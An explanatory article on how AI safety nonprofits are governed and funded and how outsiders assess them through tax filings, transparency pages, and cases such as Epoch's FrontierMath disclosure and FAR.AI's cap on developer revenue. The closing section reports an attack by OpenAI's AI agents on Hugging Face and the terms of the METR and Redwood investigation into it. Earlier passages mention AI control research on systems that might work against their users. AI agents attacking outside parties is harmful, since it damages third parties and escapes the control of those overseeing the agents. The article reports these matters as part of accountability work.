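# How AI safety nonprofits are run, and how outsiders judge them

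## What are AI safety nonprofits, and to whom do they answer?

AI safety nonprofits are charities and similar bodies whose main purpose is to reduce the risks of advanced artificial intelligence. Most of them worry about large-scale harm, such as someone using an AI system to design a biological weapon or a company building systems it cannot control. One of the earliest, the Singularity Institute, was founded in 2000 and became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013. It was spending about $500,000 a year in 2011, when Holden Karnofsky of the charity evaluator GiveWell interviewed its staff. Coefficient Giving, the field's largest funder, known as Open Philanthropy until 2025, is on track to commit over $1 billion to AI safety in 2026, according to its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026).

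Growth on that scale has intensified an old argument about whether these organisations are well run and whether they achieve anything. The two questions tend to merge because nobody can measure an AI safety charity's effect directly. Donors and critics instead look at how its managers behave, whom it hires, what it pays and what it claims about itself.

### What the organisations do

Much of the money goes to research. Resolution, which Geoffrey Irving leads, works on alignment, the problem of making AI systems reliably pursue what people intend. It was founded in June 2026, and a few weeks later Pirate Wires reported a $160 million commitment to it (*Resolution lands $160M commitment*, 2026). Redwood Research studies "AI control", ways to use a system safely even when it might be working against its users. Coefficient Giving's grantmakers have recommended more than $70 million for Redwood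 over two years. Epoch AI collects data on how fast AI is advancing, and a three-year, $68 million renewal will help it roughly triple its capacity. The research group FAR.AI secured more than $30 million in funding commitments in 2025, according to *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026).

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) does the narrower work of evaluating models. It measures what the most advanced AI agents can do and whether their developers are on track to lose control of them, then publishes the results. Its website lists 25 technical staff and seven in operations, besides its leadership and policy staff. In August 2026 it reported about $71 million in commitments from the previous six months, according to AI Engineer's *AI evaluation and safety research*.

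Other groups train people. MATS runs a 12-week research fellowship that pairs newcomers with established researchers, and takes 100 fellows twice a year, according to a fundraising note by its representative Ryan Kidd. BlueDot Impact started as a training organisation in 2022. It grew from 6 to 20 people in six months and plans to reach around 50 within a year, according to its chief executive, cited in Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a running digest of AI safety funding.

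Policy and campaigning groups use different methods to try to change what governments do. GovAI writes analysis for officials and companies. According to its *Annual Report 2025* (2026), its research team grew from 11 people to 17 in 2025, and 74 people went through its three-month fellowship. ControlAI lobbies legislators directly and, with fewer than 15 people, has assembled a coalition of over 110 UK lawmakers who recognise superintelligence (AI far more capable than humans) as a national security threat. PauseAI organises volunteers and protests in favour of halting development of the most advanced systems.

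These categories overlap. GovAI trains people as well as writing reports, and BlueDot now makes grants. AI companies and government bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute also work on similar problems, but unlike charities, they answer to shareholders or ministers.

### Why it is hard to tell whether they succeed

An AI safety nonprofit gets little feedback from the people it serves. A bakery that sells bad bread loses customers, and the owner finds out within days. A clinic is harder to judge, but its patients know whether they got better and can complain. An AI safety nonprofit serves the general public, including people not yet born, but almost none of them know it exists, and the donors who pay for its work don't use it themselves.

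Berger and Oehlsen argue in *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security* that philanthropy has a role in this area because companies have comparatively weak commercial incentives to invest in safety, so the market supplies too little of it. The argument is reasonable, but without a market these nonprofits also lack customers, whose buying decisions would be the easiest test of quality.

A nonprofit that succeeds in preventing a disaster may also have nothing visible to show for it. In a GovAI report, Luca Righetti considered a case in which AI systems enable many more science graduates to produce a dangerous virus and also help them plan an attack. He estimated that the yearly chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker might then rise from 0.15% to 1.0%, though the forecasts he gathered were highly uncertain. Suppose a nonprofit somehow prevented that whole increase. At those yearly rates,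 the chance of ten years without such an epidemic would be about 98.5%, compared with about 90% if the nonprofit had failed completely. Because ten years without an epidemic are likely either way, a donor could learn almost nothing from them about whether the money worked.

People who try to judge these organisations therefore rely on proxies, and the training programme MATS provides examples of the usual ones. An *output* is something an organisation produces and can count, such as the 446 fellows MATS counts over four years. An *outcome* is a change in the world that follows from the output. MATS reports that roughly 80% of its alumni work in AI safety or security, though Kidd applies that figure only to alumni from before 2025. *Counterfactual impact* is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without the organisation. For example, Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the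 AI model evaluation group Apollo Research, says that Apollo "almost certainly would not have happened without MATS".

Each of these claims matters more to a donor than the one before it, and is harder to check. Anyone could in principle count the fellows. The 80% figure doesn't show how many of these people would have entered the field anyway, and all of them had already chosen to apply to an AI safety fellowship. Hobbhahn is well placed to know how his own organisation began, but he is also a MATS alumnus and mentor.

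AI safety nonprofits would benefit from a *feedback loop*, a regular outside test of whether their work succeeds. Karnofsky asked the Singularity Institute for something like this in 2011. He saw few achievements there that he found impressive, such as patents, publications or commercially viable inventions, and he told the staff that pursuing them would make the institute accountable to "something other than your own intuitions". The staff agreed about publications and said they were already trying to get into academic journals. They disagreed about patents and products, because knowledge that helps people build general AI could work directly against their mission. Karnofsky answered that they could pick harmless applications, such as speech recognition. The staff's objection has some force, but an outsider can't easily tell a group that holds back dangerous results from one that has none.

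### Who has power over them

A nonprofit's board is legally responsible for it. Most US nonprofits are corporations under state law, and their directors owe them a duty of care and a duty of loyalty. The duty of care requires directors to be as attentive as a reasonably prudent person would be in their position, which includes reading the accounts, asking questions and supervising the chief executive. The duty of loyalty requires them to put the organisation's interests before their own, so a director with a conflict of interest (a personal or financial tie that could bias a decision) should declare it and stay out of the vote. Lawyers often add a duty of obedience, which is to keep the organisation within the law and true to its stated purpose. Trustees of charities in England and Wales have much the same duties. They must pursue the charity's purposes for the public benefit, manage its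 resources responsibly and act with reasonable care and skill, and they are normally unpaid. PauseAI has a similar rule that donations may pay for staff and freelancers but not for the board.

None of this requires a board to be right. US courts seldom second-guess a decision that directors made in good faith and on reasonable information. A board that spends $20 million on a line of research that leads nowhere hasn't broken the law by doing so, and the decision may not have been a mistake.

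Regulators enforce the duties and focus on abuse. The US tax authority can tax insiders who take excessive pay and withdraw the tax exemption of a charity that enriches its insiders, backs political candidates or lobbies too much. It also requires most charities to file a public yearly return, Form 990. State attorneys general can sue directors. In England and Wales, the Charity Commission can open an inquiry and suspend or remove trustees. Ordinary donors have much less recourse. In the United States, they usually cannot sue a charity over how it spent a gift unless the gift came with enforceable terms.

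Under *fiscal sponsorship*, an established organization receives the money and employs the staff of a project that has no legal entity of its own. The host organization's board has the legal duties, no matter who runs the project from day to day. METR began in roughly this way, as a project inside another charity, the Alignment Research Center.

Large funders have the most practical power, because they can decline to renew a grant and can attach conditions to it. Of Coefficient Giving's $160 million grant to Resolution, $108 million is a base grant, and the other $52 million depends on "a combination of hiring success and compute needs", according to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*. As Resolution describes them, these conditions concern how fast it can grow. Funders would judge the quality of its research later, when it needs more money.

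Staff know the most about an organisation, and they can object internally, resign or talk to outsiders. An organisation that depends on a few rare specialists has to take that seriously. But doing so puts their income at risk and, in a small field, their next job too. Journalists can publish what a board would rather keep quiet, but they cannot make anyone act on it.

The remaining check, public criticism online, is peculiar to this field. Many people in the field read and write on two public websites, LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum, where a critic can publish a long assessment of an organisation and get replies from its staff. The series *Critiques of Prominent AI Safety Labs* assessed organisations that had received more than $10 million a year. Few organisations once met that threshold. Redwood's new grant alone comes to about $35 million a year and Epoch's to about $23 million,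 so volunteer critics now have many more large organisations to cover.

### One dominant funder

How much any of these checks can do depends on where the money comes from, and most of it comes from one place. Manifund's figures, many of which it describes as best guesses, look like this:

| Funder | Given in 2025 ($ million) | Expected in 2026 ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 409 | 1,000 |
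| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | 250 |
| Longview Philanthropy | 60 | 200 |
| Macroscopic | 30 | 100 |
| Astralis Foundation | not given | 100 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 35 | 64 |
| Lightcone Commons | 0 | 45 |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | 15 | 40 |
| Five smaller funders together | 17 | 53 |

Coefficient Giving accounts for about 72% of the listed money in 2025 and about 54% of the total expected for 2026. These shares are approximate because some funders give to others on the list, so the totals count that money twice. Manifund's 2025 figure for Coefficient also combines two Coefficient funds, one of which covers catastrophic risks more generally. Coefficient's own figure for technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding that year is $351 million, up from $168 million in 2024. Using that figure would lower its 2025 share only to 69%.

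The fall to 54% partly reflects healthy diversification, but a good part of it rests on the $250 million that Manifund expects from the OpenAI Foundation. The foundation is a nonprofit with a large stake in OpenAI, and by 1 November 2026 it had not published a list of its AI resilience grants. The funders are also less separate than the table suggests. Coefficient's money comes mainly from Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a Facebook co-founder, through their foundation Good Ventures. Moskovitz also supplied $29 million of the $63 million that the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended in its main 2026 round. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* says other donors contributed over $200 million through the organization in 2025, but that total covers every cause it supports, including global health and animal welfare.

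Few people at Coefficient make grant decisions, and a typical grant now needs active approval from one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it. According to *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a recruiting post for Coefficient's AI teams, dozens of philanthropists hope to put tens of billions of dollars into AI safety and governance over the next several years, but most of that money depends on a tiny number of advisers who can find and vet projects. Decisions are also quick. Resolution's grant was confirmed six weeks after the first conversation, and a $10 million grant for a new institute of mathematicians took 12 days.

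Coefficient defends the speed by arguing that transformative AI may arrive within a few years and that organisations need time to hire. It can also show that it tolerates some disagreement. Berger and Oehlsen mention two papers, both from groups that Open Philanthropy had funded, that pointed in opposite directions on whether language models make biological attacks easier. That is good evidence against the idea that the money buys a single opinion, but it does less to address the worry about error. If Coefficient misjudges an organisation that it alone funds, as with Resolution at the start, there is no other large donor who can notice and withdraw.

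Nonprofits can spread this risk. METR names more than a dozen supporters, and Coefficient is not among them. METR has taken no funding from AI companies and refuses donations from employees of the leading ones, though it uses free credits from AI companies to run their models.

Someone with $500 to give is in a weaker position than any of these funders, because they cannot interview the staff or read an internal budget, and withholding the gift would change nothing. They have to rely on somebody else's judgement, and public assessments are one source. *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?* (2026), for example, counted 125 signatories after sixteen months' work by about three full-time advisers and concluded that further funding was likely to be among the most cost-effective options.

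The other is to follow Coefficient, but its grants are hard to interpret. A refusal doesn't necessarily mean that a project is weak, because Coefficient says it turns down good proposals to concentrate on its most important bets. A large grant suggests that somebody with access was impressed, though ties between funder and grantee may have affected that judgement. It also makes a small gift harder to justify. Kidd described MATS as "well-funded by Coefficient Giving" in a note asking for donations to expand. A donor who reads that has to guess whether $500 would pay for something new or for something Coefficient would have covered anyway.

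## What can an outsider learn from tax filings?

A donor who distrusts a US charity's publicity can read its Form 990, the return it files each year with the Internal Revenue Service (IRS). The charity must show a copy to anyone who asks. An officer signs the form under penalty of perjury, and the charity must file one even for a bad year.

Small nonprofits have less to file. Those with less than $200,000 in revenue and less than $500,000 in assets may use a shorter form, and those with less than $50,000 in revenue need only send an electronic "postcard" to confirm that they still exist, according to *Model Evaluation And Threat Research*, METR's page in ProPublica's free database of returns. A new AI safety group may therefore disclose almost nothing about its finances in its first year or two.

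### What the form shows

MIRI's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* (2025), which covers 2024, opens with a one-page summary of income, spending, assets and debts. MIRI took in $1,534,913 in 2024 and spent $6,508,701. Donations brought in less than $600,000, and most of the rest came from investments and sales of assets. MIRI ended the year with $16,493,789 in assets and $1,251,574 in debts.

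Later pages break the spending down by type of cost, such as salaries or travel, and by function, meaning programmes (the work the charity exists to do), management or fundraising. MIRI put about $5.0 million, or 77% of its spending, under programmes. This share is a weak measure of efficiency, though donors sometimes use it as one. Managers have some discretion over how to split shared costs, and a charity that spent 95% of its budget on useless research would still have a very high share.

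The form also has space for a charity to describe what it accomplished. MIRI listed three publications from 2024, including one on ways to verify international agreements about AI, along with appearances on PBS NewsHour and in other media. MIRI described these outputs itself, and the IRS does not judge the quality of the research.

The pay section is more revealing. A charity must name all its officers and directors, even those it pays nothing, along with its key employees and up to five other staff who earned more than $100,000. It must also name its five highest-paid independent contractors who received more than $100,000 each. Separate columns show pay from the charity, pay from related organisations, and other compensation, so a reader who looks only at the first can badly underestimate someone's pay. ProPublica lists $172,737 from METR for Elizabeth Barnes, who was chief technology officer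 and chief executive in 2024, and another $75,637 from a related organisation. ProPublica's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Inc* lists zeros in the first two columns for MIRI's chief financial officer and $117,221 in the third.

The checklist in the middle of the form covers possible self-dealing. The charity must say whether it made grants to insiders, had loans outstanding with them, or did business with a director, a major donor or their relatives. If it answers yes, it must give details on a separate schedule. It must also say whether it engaged in any "excess benefit" transactions, in which an insider gets more from the charity than they give in return. The checklist also covers lobbying, which matters for the campaigning groups.

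### What it leaves out

The most important information missing from public filings is donors' names. Charities report their large donors to the IRS, but most can remove the names from the public copy. A patient reader can sometimes identify donors from the donors' own filings, because private foundations must list the grants they make, and other charities must list grants of more than $5,000 to US organisations. But this search often ends at a donor-advised fund, an account at a sponsoring charity from which a donor recommends grants, because the sponsor is listed as the giver.

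Fiscal sponsorship hides spending in a similar way. METR's net assets (what it owned minus what it owed) at the end of 2024 were $5,404,631, the same as its surplus for the year, so it had started 2024 with no net assets of its own. An outsider would have to separate METR's earlier costs, from when it was a project of the Alignment Research Center, from that charity's totals.

Returns also come late. An organisation whose financial year ends in December has until mid-May to file and can extend that to mid-November. MIRI's officers signed the 2024 return on 7 November 2025, when some of the spending in it was 22 months old. MIRI's *Transparency and Financials* lists an anonymous cryptocurrency investor who gave at least $500,000 in 2026. The return covering that gift may not appear until November 2027.

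Charities in England and Wales work to a similar timetable but disclose different things. All but the smallest must file accounts with the Charity Commission within ten months of the end of their financial year, and the Commission puts them on a public register. The trustees must add a report on what the charity did and how it benefited the public, which usually describes the charity's work more fully than a Form 990 does. The accounts must disclose payments to trustees and dealings with people connected to them. Larger charities also report the total pay of their senior managers and how many employees earned over £60,000, in bands of £10,000. They don't have to name these staff, so an outsider usually can't find out what a particular researcher earns.

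A research group inside a university may not appear on the charity register. In 2011 a reader of Brandon Reinhart's *SIAI—An Examination* (2011) wanted to look up the Future of Humanity Institute, an Oxford University research group that has since closed. Another reader found no entry for it at the Charity Commission, but a web search turned up the institute's own reports on its activities and budget.

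### Reinhart and the Singularity Institute

Reinhart's post was an early attempt by an outsider to judge an AI safety nonprofit from its tax returns. He had no connection with the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (SIAI) and had never given it money. He downloaded its returns for 2002 to 2009 and copied the numbers into a spreadsheet. He concluded that he had been "off base on all counts" in expecting an organisation that lost money, relied on many small donations and paid its co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky about $70,000.

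A few wealthy people supplied most of the money. In 2007 three of them gave about $323,000: the investor Peter Thiel ($125,000), Robert Zahra ($123,000) and Brian Cartmell ($75,000). Reinhart could see this only because the institute's 2009 return listed large gifts from earlier years. He relied on a conversation with the institute for information about Thiel's 2006 donation.

The institute had run a surplus in every year except 2008, but its assets would not have covered a year of spending. This was still true after Reinhart's data ended. ProPublica lists net assets of $439,831 at the end of 2010, enough for about eight months at that year's rate of spending. By the end of 2011, net assets would have covered only about five months. Reinhart's suggestion to save more was reasonable, because the institute had so few large donors that losing one could have forced cuts within months. A donor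 might still prefer an organisation with small reserves to one with several years' worth, since a new gift is more likely to change what the smaller-reserve organisation does.

The 2009 return also reported a theft of $118,803, equal to about 13% of the institute's 2010 revenue. The theft explained why the institute had less money at the end of the year than its income and spending implied. Outsiders couldn't learn from the return how anyone managed to take so much, which is a question about management.

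Some of the other oddities were clerical. The institute's opening balance for 2006 was $70,179 lower than its 2005 figures implied. Reinhart noticed that the gap was close to a $72,000 programme expense from 2005 and guessed that the institute had left most of that expense out of its calculation. Later returns contained the balances he expected, so he concluded that no money was missing.

Reinhart's worst mistake was to overstate Yudkowsky's pay in his first draft, *SIAI Fundraising*, which he posted in April 2011. One section of the 2009 return gave it as $95,550. Another listed a programme expense of $83,934 next to a description of Yudkowsky's work that year, when he finished a long series of blog posts and began turning them into a book. Reinhart mistook this expense for extra pay and put the total at about $180,000. One past donor called it "the worst thing I've ever learned about SIAI".

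Yudkowsky replied that he had received only his standard salary. Reinhart had added together figures from two sections of the form that overlap. The programme section lists costs by project and the pay section lists pay by person, so the salary of someone who works on a project can appear in both. Reinhart said he would have noticed the double counting if he had totalled the programme section. He apologised and corrected the post. One reader, who had never donated, partly because he assumed salaries were high, sent the institute $10 to make amends.

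Even $95,550 seemed too high to Yudkowsky, who had thought $84,000 sounded right. He recalled that the institute's payroll company had counted his January 2010 salary in 2009. That is plausible, but it doesn't explain the whole difference. If $95,550 was thirteen equal monthly payments, his annual salary was about $88,200, and in early 2011 the institute's staff had told GiveWell that he made around $80,000. Reinhart pointed out that if Yudkowsky was right, the 2010 return should be missing a month of his salary, which is a sensible way to test such a claim.

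MIRI's recent returns can mislead in a similar way. In ProPublica's summary, "executive compensation" at MIRI rose from $1.3 million in 2023 to $3.1 million in 2024, but "other salaries and wages" fell from $2.8 million to $1.2 million. The two together rose by only about 4%. MIRI probably moved some of its researchers and other staff from the second heading to the first.

In his corrected version, Reinhart called the institute's allocation of funds "highly efficient", and he decided to donate more than he had pledged. The returns support part of this judgement. They show that the institute had cut officers' pay for several years while expanding its programmes, and that its annual conference had begun to bring in more than it cost. But they can't show that the research was worth paying for. Reinhart himself asked how donors would verify the value of the institute's core research in future.

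### Redwood's missing revenue

A more recent case shows how easily a correct figure can mislead. *Who Funds the Watchdogs*, a 2026 article in the newsletter Inside the Black Box, opens with Redwood Research's revenue, which fell from $10 million in 2023 to $22,060 in 2024. The article presents the drop as a sign that independent safety research is fragile when it depends on a few funders.

The revenue figures match Redwood's returns. Here are all four years in ProPublica's *Redwood Research Group Inc*, with the last column showing what Redwood owned minus what it owed:

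| Year | Revenue | Spending | Net assets at year end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | $13,904,248 | $2,341,569 | $11,562,679 |
| 2022 | $12,049,894 | $12,759,191 | $10,853,382 |
| 2023 | $10,036,347 | $12,590,834 | $8,298,895 |
| 2024 | $22,060 | $2,922,498 | $6,497,522 |

Redwood's revenue nearly vanished in 2024, but its spending also fell by 77%, which the article doesn't mention. The article reports that Redwood was "burning through assets" that fell from $12 million to $6.5 million in two years. The fall actually took one year, and about two-thirds of it matched a fall in what Redwood owed, from $3.7 million to about $63,000. Net assets fell by only $1.8 million, even though Redwood spent $2.9 million more than it took in. The other $1.1 million must come from an adjustment that the summary doesn't explain. A careful reader would look next at the full Form 990, which has a section for reconciling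 such differences.

A multi-year grant can make a charity's revenue jump in one year and fall in the next, even when its funding is steady. Under US accounting rules, a charity normally counts an unconditional grant as revenue when the funder promises it, even if the money will arrive over several years. Suppose a foundation promises a research group $9 million in December 2023 to cover the next three years, and the group spends $3 million a year. Its books will show $9 million of revenue in 2023 and none from that grant in 2024, 2025 or 2026. The group seems to have lost its funding in those last three years, though it has all the money it planned on. If the funder attaches real conditions, the charity usually can't count the money until it meets them.

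Most charities' accounts have separate columns for money with and without donor restrictions, which makes it easier to follow how restricted money is released. Rebuild Local News' *Report and Financial Statements* (2026), from a US journalism charity with no connection to AI safety, lists about $1.6 million in restricted foundation grants for 2024. The charity also "released" $1,148,540 of restricted money that year, meaning it had met the donors' terms and could use the money. The release appears as a plus in the unrestricted column and a minus in the restricted one. It adds nothing to total revenue because the charity had already counted the money when it received the grants.

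This may have happened at Redwood, which took in about $35 million in contributions from 2021 to 2023 and began 2024 with net assets equal to nearly three years of spending at its new, lower rate. It had little immediate need for another grant. But the figures would look the same if a funder had decided to stop giving, or was waiting for Redwood to use up its savings. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* acknowledges that the return lists no donors and doesn't establish the cause. The "pledges and grants receivable" line on the full balance sheet would be a useful check, because a large balance there at the end of 2023 would mean that Redwood had already counted money it was still waiting to receive.

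The returns also contain clues about why spending fell. Redwood's 2023 staff list shows that four technical employees left between June and November. Its 2022 list includes a head of operations for Constellation, a shared workspace for AI safety researchers. In 2023, a related organisation also paid him and two other senior people. If Redwood was moving the workspace into a separate body, that would explain some of the fall in its costs and debts, and some of the spending would have continued elsewhere.

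Redwood's revenue may swing just as widely in future tax filings. If it counts all of its new two-year grant of more than $70 million at once, revenue will rise sharply in one year and could fall sharply in the next. An average over several years is more informative. From 2021 to 2024 Redwood took in about $9.0 million a year and spent about $7.7 million, and neither average is a sign that it had lost its funding.

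### Comparing organisations

The 2024 returns of MIRI, Redwood and METR show how different the finances of AI safety nonprofits can look in a single year:

| Organisation | Year | Revenue | Spending | Total assets at year end | Months of spending covered by net assets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI | 2024 | $1,534,913 | $6,508,701 | $16,493,789 | 28 |
| Redwood Research | 2024 | $22,060 | $2,922,498 | $6,560,743 | 27 |
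| METR | 2024 | $13,639,155 | $8,234,524 | $6,544,206 | 8 |

MIRI's figures make more sense with a longer history. It took in $25.6 million in 2021 and less than $2 million in each of the next three years, while spending between $5 million and $7 million a year. MIRI says an anonymous cryptocurrency investor, one of its largest donors, gave in 2021 and other years, so a single gift may explain much of the spike. In 2024 MIRI was drawing on savings, which would last roughly three more years if it kept losing about $5 million a year.

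METR was the only one of the three to take in more than it spent, but it had the smallest cushion. A donor using these numbers to find an organisation that needed money might well have picked METR. In late August 2026, 2024 was still the newest year on METR's page, but METR had by then reported about $71 million in new commitments, more than eight times its 2024 spending.

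## What do organisations disclose voluntarily, and what do they withhold?

Tax returns come out late and omit donors' names, but an organisation can fill those gaps on its own website. Some AI safety nonprofits keep a transparency page for this purpose. No law specifies what the page must include, so each organisation decides, and even two of the more detailed pages have little in common.

### Transparency pages

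FAR.AI's page, *We are committed to transparency*, includes its Form 990s for 2022 to 2024 and its application for tax-exempt status, but doesn't name any funders. For most of 2022 FAR.AI was a project of another charity, Players Philanthropy Fund, and the page directs readers to that charity's filings for the early months. Most of the other documents are policies on consulting, discrimination, bribery and whistleblowing. The whistleblowing policy lets employees report suspected illegal or dishonest conduct to their supervisor, the chief executive or any board member, but provides no way to report it to anyone outside the organisation. FAR.AI may dismiss a colleague who retaliates against an employee for reporting.

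The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Transparency* discloses more about money than about policies. The center (CLR) is a London charity that studies how advanced AI could cause suffering on a very large scale. It names four institutional donors, including Coefficient Giving and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, but doesn't say how much each gave. It also publishes budgets for recent years and traces its finances back to 2013, when volunteers did all the work and it spent nothing. The budgets show only planned spending, so readers have to look up what CLR actually spent in the accounts it files with the Charity Commission. CLR does volunteer the awkward fact that a funding shortfall made its 2023 budget much smaller than the previous year's.

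An older version of CLR's *Transparency* named the five trustees and committed the charity to "learning from its mistakes". The version updated in October 2026 mentions the board without naming its members and drops the line about mistakes. Omitting the names matters little, because the Charity Commission's register lists trustees. The older version was dated December 2021 but included a 2024 budget, so the date on such a page doesn't always show how old it is.

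Neither organisation's page lists any mistakes. GiveWell has kept a public list of its own mistakes for years, so the practice is feasible. But a charity that publishes its mistakes can look worse than one that made the same mistakes and kept quiet, so donors who want disclosure have to avoid penalising charities for it.

### FAR.AI's cap on money from developers

FAR.AI tests AI models and also sells advice to the companies that build them. A client that dislikes a finding can hire another adviser, which gives FAR.AI a reason to soften its criticism.

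FAR.AI limits this pressure by capping revenue from for-profit AI developers, and from charities acting on their behalf, at 10% of its total revenue in any year. It could lose all of this funding and still keep at least 90% of its income.

However, the cap rises and falls with donations. Suppose FAR.AI recorded $27 million from other sources in one year, because it had to count a multi-year grant all at once, and $1.8 million the next. Developers could pay it up to $3 million in the first year but only $200,000 in the second, even if its work stayed the same. A cap based on average income over several years would be steadier.

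FAR.AI's leadership must approve every engagement, and the organisation charges companies market rates where practical to avoid subsidising them. It keeps the right to publish what it learns, except confidential information, and says it has turned down contracts that would have restricted this right. It may withhold a result to prevent clear harm, for example if the result reveals a weakness that the developer hasn't yet fixed, but not to protect a company from its competitors.

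The exception for confidential information is large. FAR.AI signs non-disclosure agreements and warns that it often can't comment on the work they cover, including its tests of unreleased models. It promises never to sign away its freedom to comment on models that are already public. An outsider might therefore never learn that FAR.AI found a problem before a model's release, but could still read its criticism of the model afterwards.

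FAR.AI also promises to disclose the share of its revenue that comes from consulting for developers, but its transparency page gives no figure. Consulting fees would normally appear on its Form 990 under "program service revenue", which may also include fees from governments and other clients, so that line gives an approximate upper limit.

The cap applies only to revenue, and companies can do favours in other ways. Free access to an unreleased model may be worth more to a research group than money, because only the developer can supply it. Personal donations from a developer's staff seem to fall outside the cap, as does the prospect of a job. A researcher who hopes to join an AI company has a reason to stay on good terms with it, even if FAR.AI has never taken its money. The policy doesn't settle whether a grant from the OpenAI Foundation, which has a stake in OpenAI, would count towards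 the 10%.

### Epoch AI and FrontierMath

Epoch AI got into trouble over money from OpenAI mainly because it had not disclosed the arrangement at first. In November 2024, Epoch announced FrontierMath, a set of very hard, unpublished mathematics problems it had created to test AI models. Models such as GPT-4 and Gemini solved less than 2% of them at the time, according to Fortune (2025). On 20 December, OpenAI announced that its new model, o3, had scored about 25%. The same day, Epoch issued a new version of its FrontierMath paper that, for the first time, thanked OpenAI for its support.

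In January 2025 an Epoch contractor complained in a LessWrong post, *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, that the mathematicians who wrote the problems hadn't known who was paying. They had signed agreements to keep the problems secret, and Epoch had told them not even to email about the problems. Most of the more than 60 contributors believed that only Epoch would use their work, according to a summary of the post in The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*.

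Epoch then explained the arrangement in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*. OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned them. It had the solutions too, except for a "holdout" set of 50 problems that Epoch was still finalising, whose solutions it would keep for independent tests. Epoch could test any company's models and publish the results, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to share the problems. Different people had learned different parts of this at different times:

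| When | Who learned something | What they learned |
|---|---|---|
| Before the announcement | Some contributors | An AI company was paying, but not which one |
| November 2024 | The public | FrontierMath existed, with no mention of OpenAI |
| 20 December 2024 | The public | OpenAI had supported the benchmark |
| January 2025 | The public | OpenAI owned the problems and had most of the solutions |

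Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch's associate director, apologised in a comment under the post. He wrote that the contract had barred Epoch from revealing the funder, or OpenAI's access to the data, until around the launch of o3, and that Epoch should have "negotiated harder". Epoch added in a fuller statement that the contract had never stopped it from telling contributors that an unnamed AI company was the sponsor. The contract therefore explains why Epoch didn't name OpenAI in November, but not why many of the mathematicians never heard that a company was involved. Epoch also gave no reason for waiting until January to explain who owned the problems.

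Some critics doubted the 25% score because OpenAI had the answers to most of the test. Besiroglu replied that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train its models on the problems. One reader told Epoch to get that in writing, and a contributor answered that even a written promise would be hard to check. Epoch's lead mathematician thought the score was genuine, but wrote that Epoch couldn't vouch for it until it had tested the model on the holdout set. That set was still in development, although Besiroglu had written as if it already existed.

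Others objected that the benchmark could help OpenAI build stronger models. A company that can run a hard test whenever it likes can use it to compare many small design changes, even without training on the questions. An occasional score from Epoch for a finished model would help developers much less. One commenter agreed but still thought FrontierMath worthwhile, because the public would gain more from good information about AI progress than it would lose from slightly faster progress. Mathematicians could reasonably take either view, but those who didn't know about OpenAI's involvement couldn't consider it when deciding whether to contribute.

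Epoch promised to tell future contributors about industry funding and data access before they took part, and to disclose both publicly. Epoch AI's *Funders* now lists its work with OpenAI, including two further projects in 2026, and its projects with Google DeepMind, xAI and Anthropic. It usually gives the date and sum for donations of $70,000 or more, but it gives no sums for company contracts. A LessWrong commenter roughly estimated that FrontierMath had cost between $400,000 and $2 million. Coefficient Giving's main grant to Epoch in 2024 was $4.1 million, so on that estimate OpenAI could have been a minor client or a very important one.

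Epoch also discloses that it invests part of its funds in semiconductor and AI stocks. It argues that these investments would give it more money in the scenarios where its work matters most. The investments also give it a modest financial interest in the industry it measures.

### How evaluators deal with developers

An evaluator that refuses a developer's money still depends on the developer for access to unreleased models. METR takes no money from AI companies, but in an earlier fundraising note, Barnes wrote that it was open to donations from their employees, as long as the donors weren't senior decision-makers and supplied less than half of its funding.

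METR discloses less about its access to models. *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality, which cover METR's funding and company relationships as well as the models it tests. At the strictest level, only the researchers directly involved know which developer they are working with, and they refer to the model by a codename. This protects companies' secrets, but outsiders may not know that an evaluation is happening.

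*Clarifying METR's auditing role* explains that companies had given METR some access and free computing credits without making the formal commitments it wanted. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI later all let METR test internal models for a joint report in May 2026. According to METR, the companies could approve which of their non-public evidence appeared in the report but had no editorial control.

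METR and Redwood worked under tighter terms that summer, when they investigated an attack by OpenAI's AI agents on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes these terms in detail. The investigators took no payment, but they used about $400,000 of free credits to run OpenAI's models. That is about 3% of METR's 2024 revenue, so it would fit easily under a cap like FAR.AI's. But they relied on OpenAI more than this figure suggests, because they had far too much material to read in the time available and left most of the analysis to an OpenAI model that had taken part in the attack.

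OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions. Six resembled questions that METR had already proposed for such investigations, and OpenAI requested the seventh. The agreement excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards and planned fixes. Wijk and colleagues explain that the investigators could request data but couldn't query the main model involved or search OpenAI's systems themselves. OpenAI had planned for two days on site, but it invited the investigators back twice to fill gaps they had pointed out, for a total of six days.

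OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report, except a high-level description of the scope and terms. It also allowed only thirty direct quotations from the agents' reasoning. In return, the investigators could state on the first page whether the cuts had affected anything important. They wrote that OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where the report noted it.

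OpenAI also commented on the draft, and the investigators changed some of its structure, emphasis and tone in response. They acknowledged that they had worried their work might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future, and that this had influenced some of their judgement calls, but they stood by their conclusions. Rules about money would not address this kind of pressure, because it comes from wanting to be given access again.

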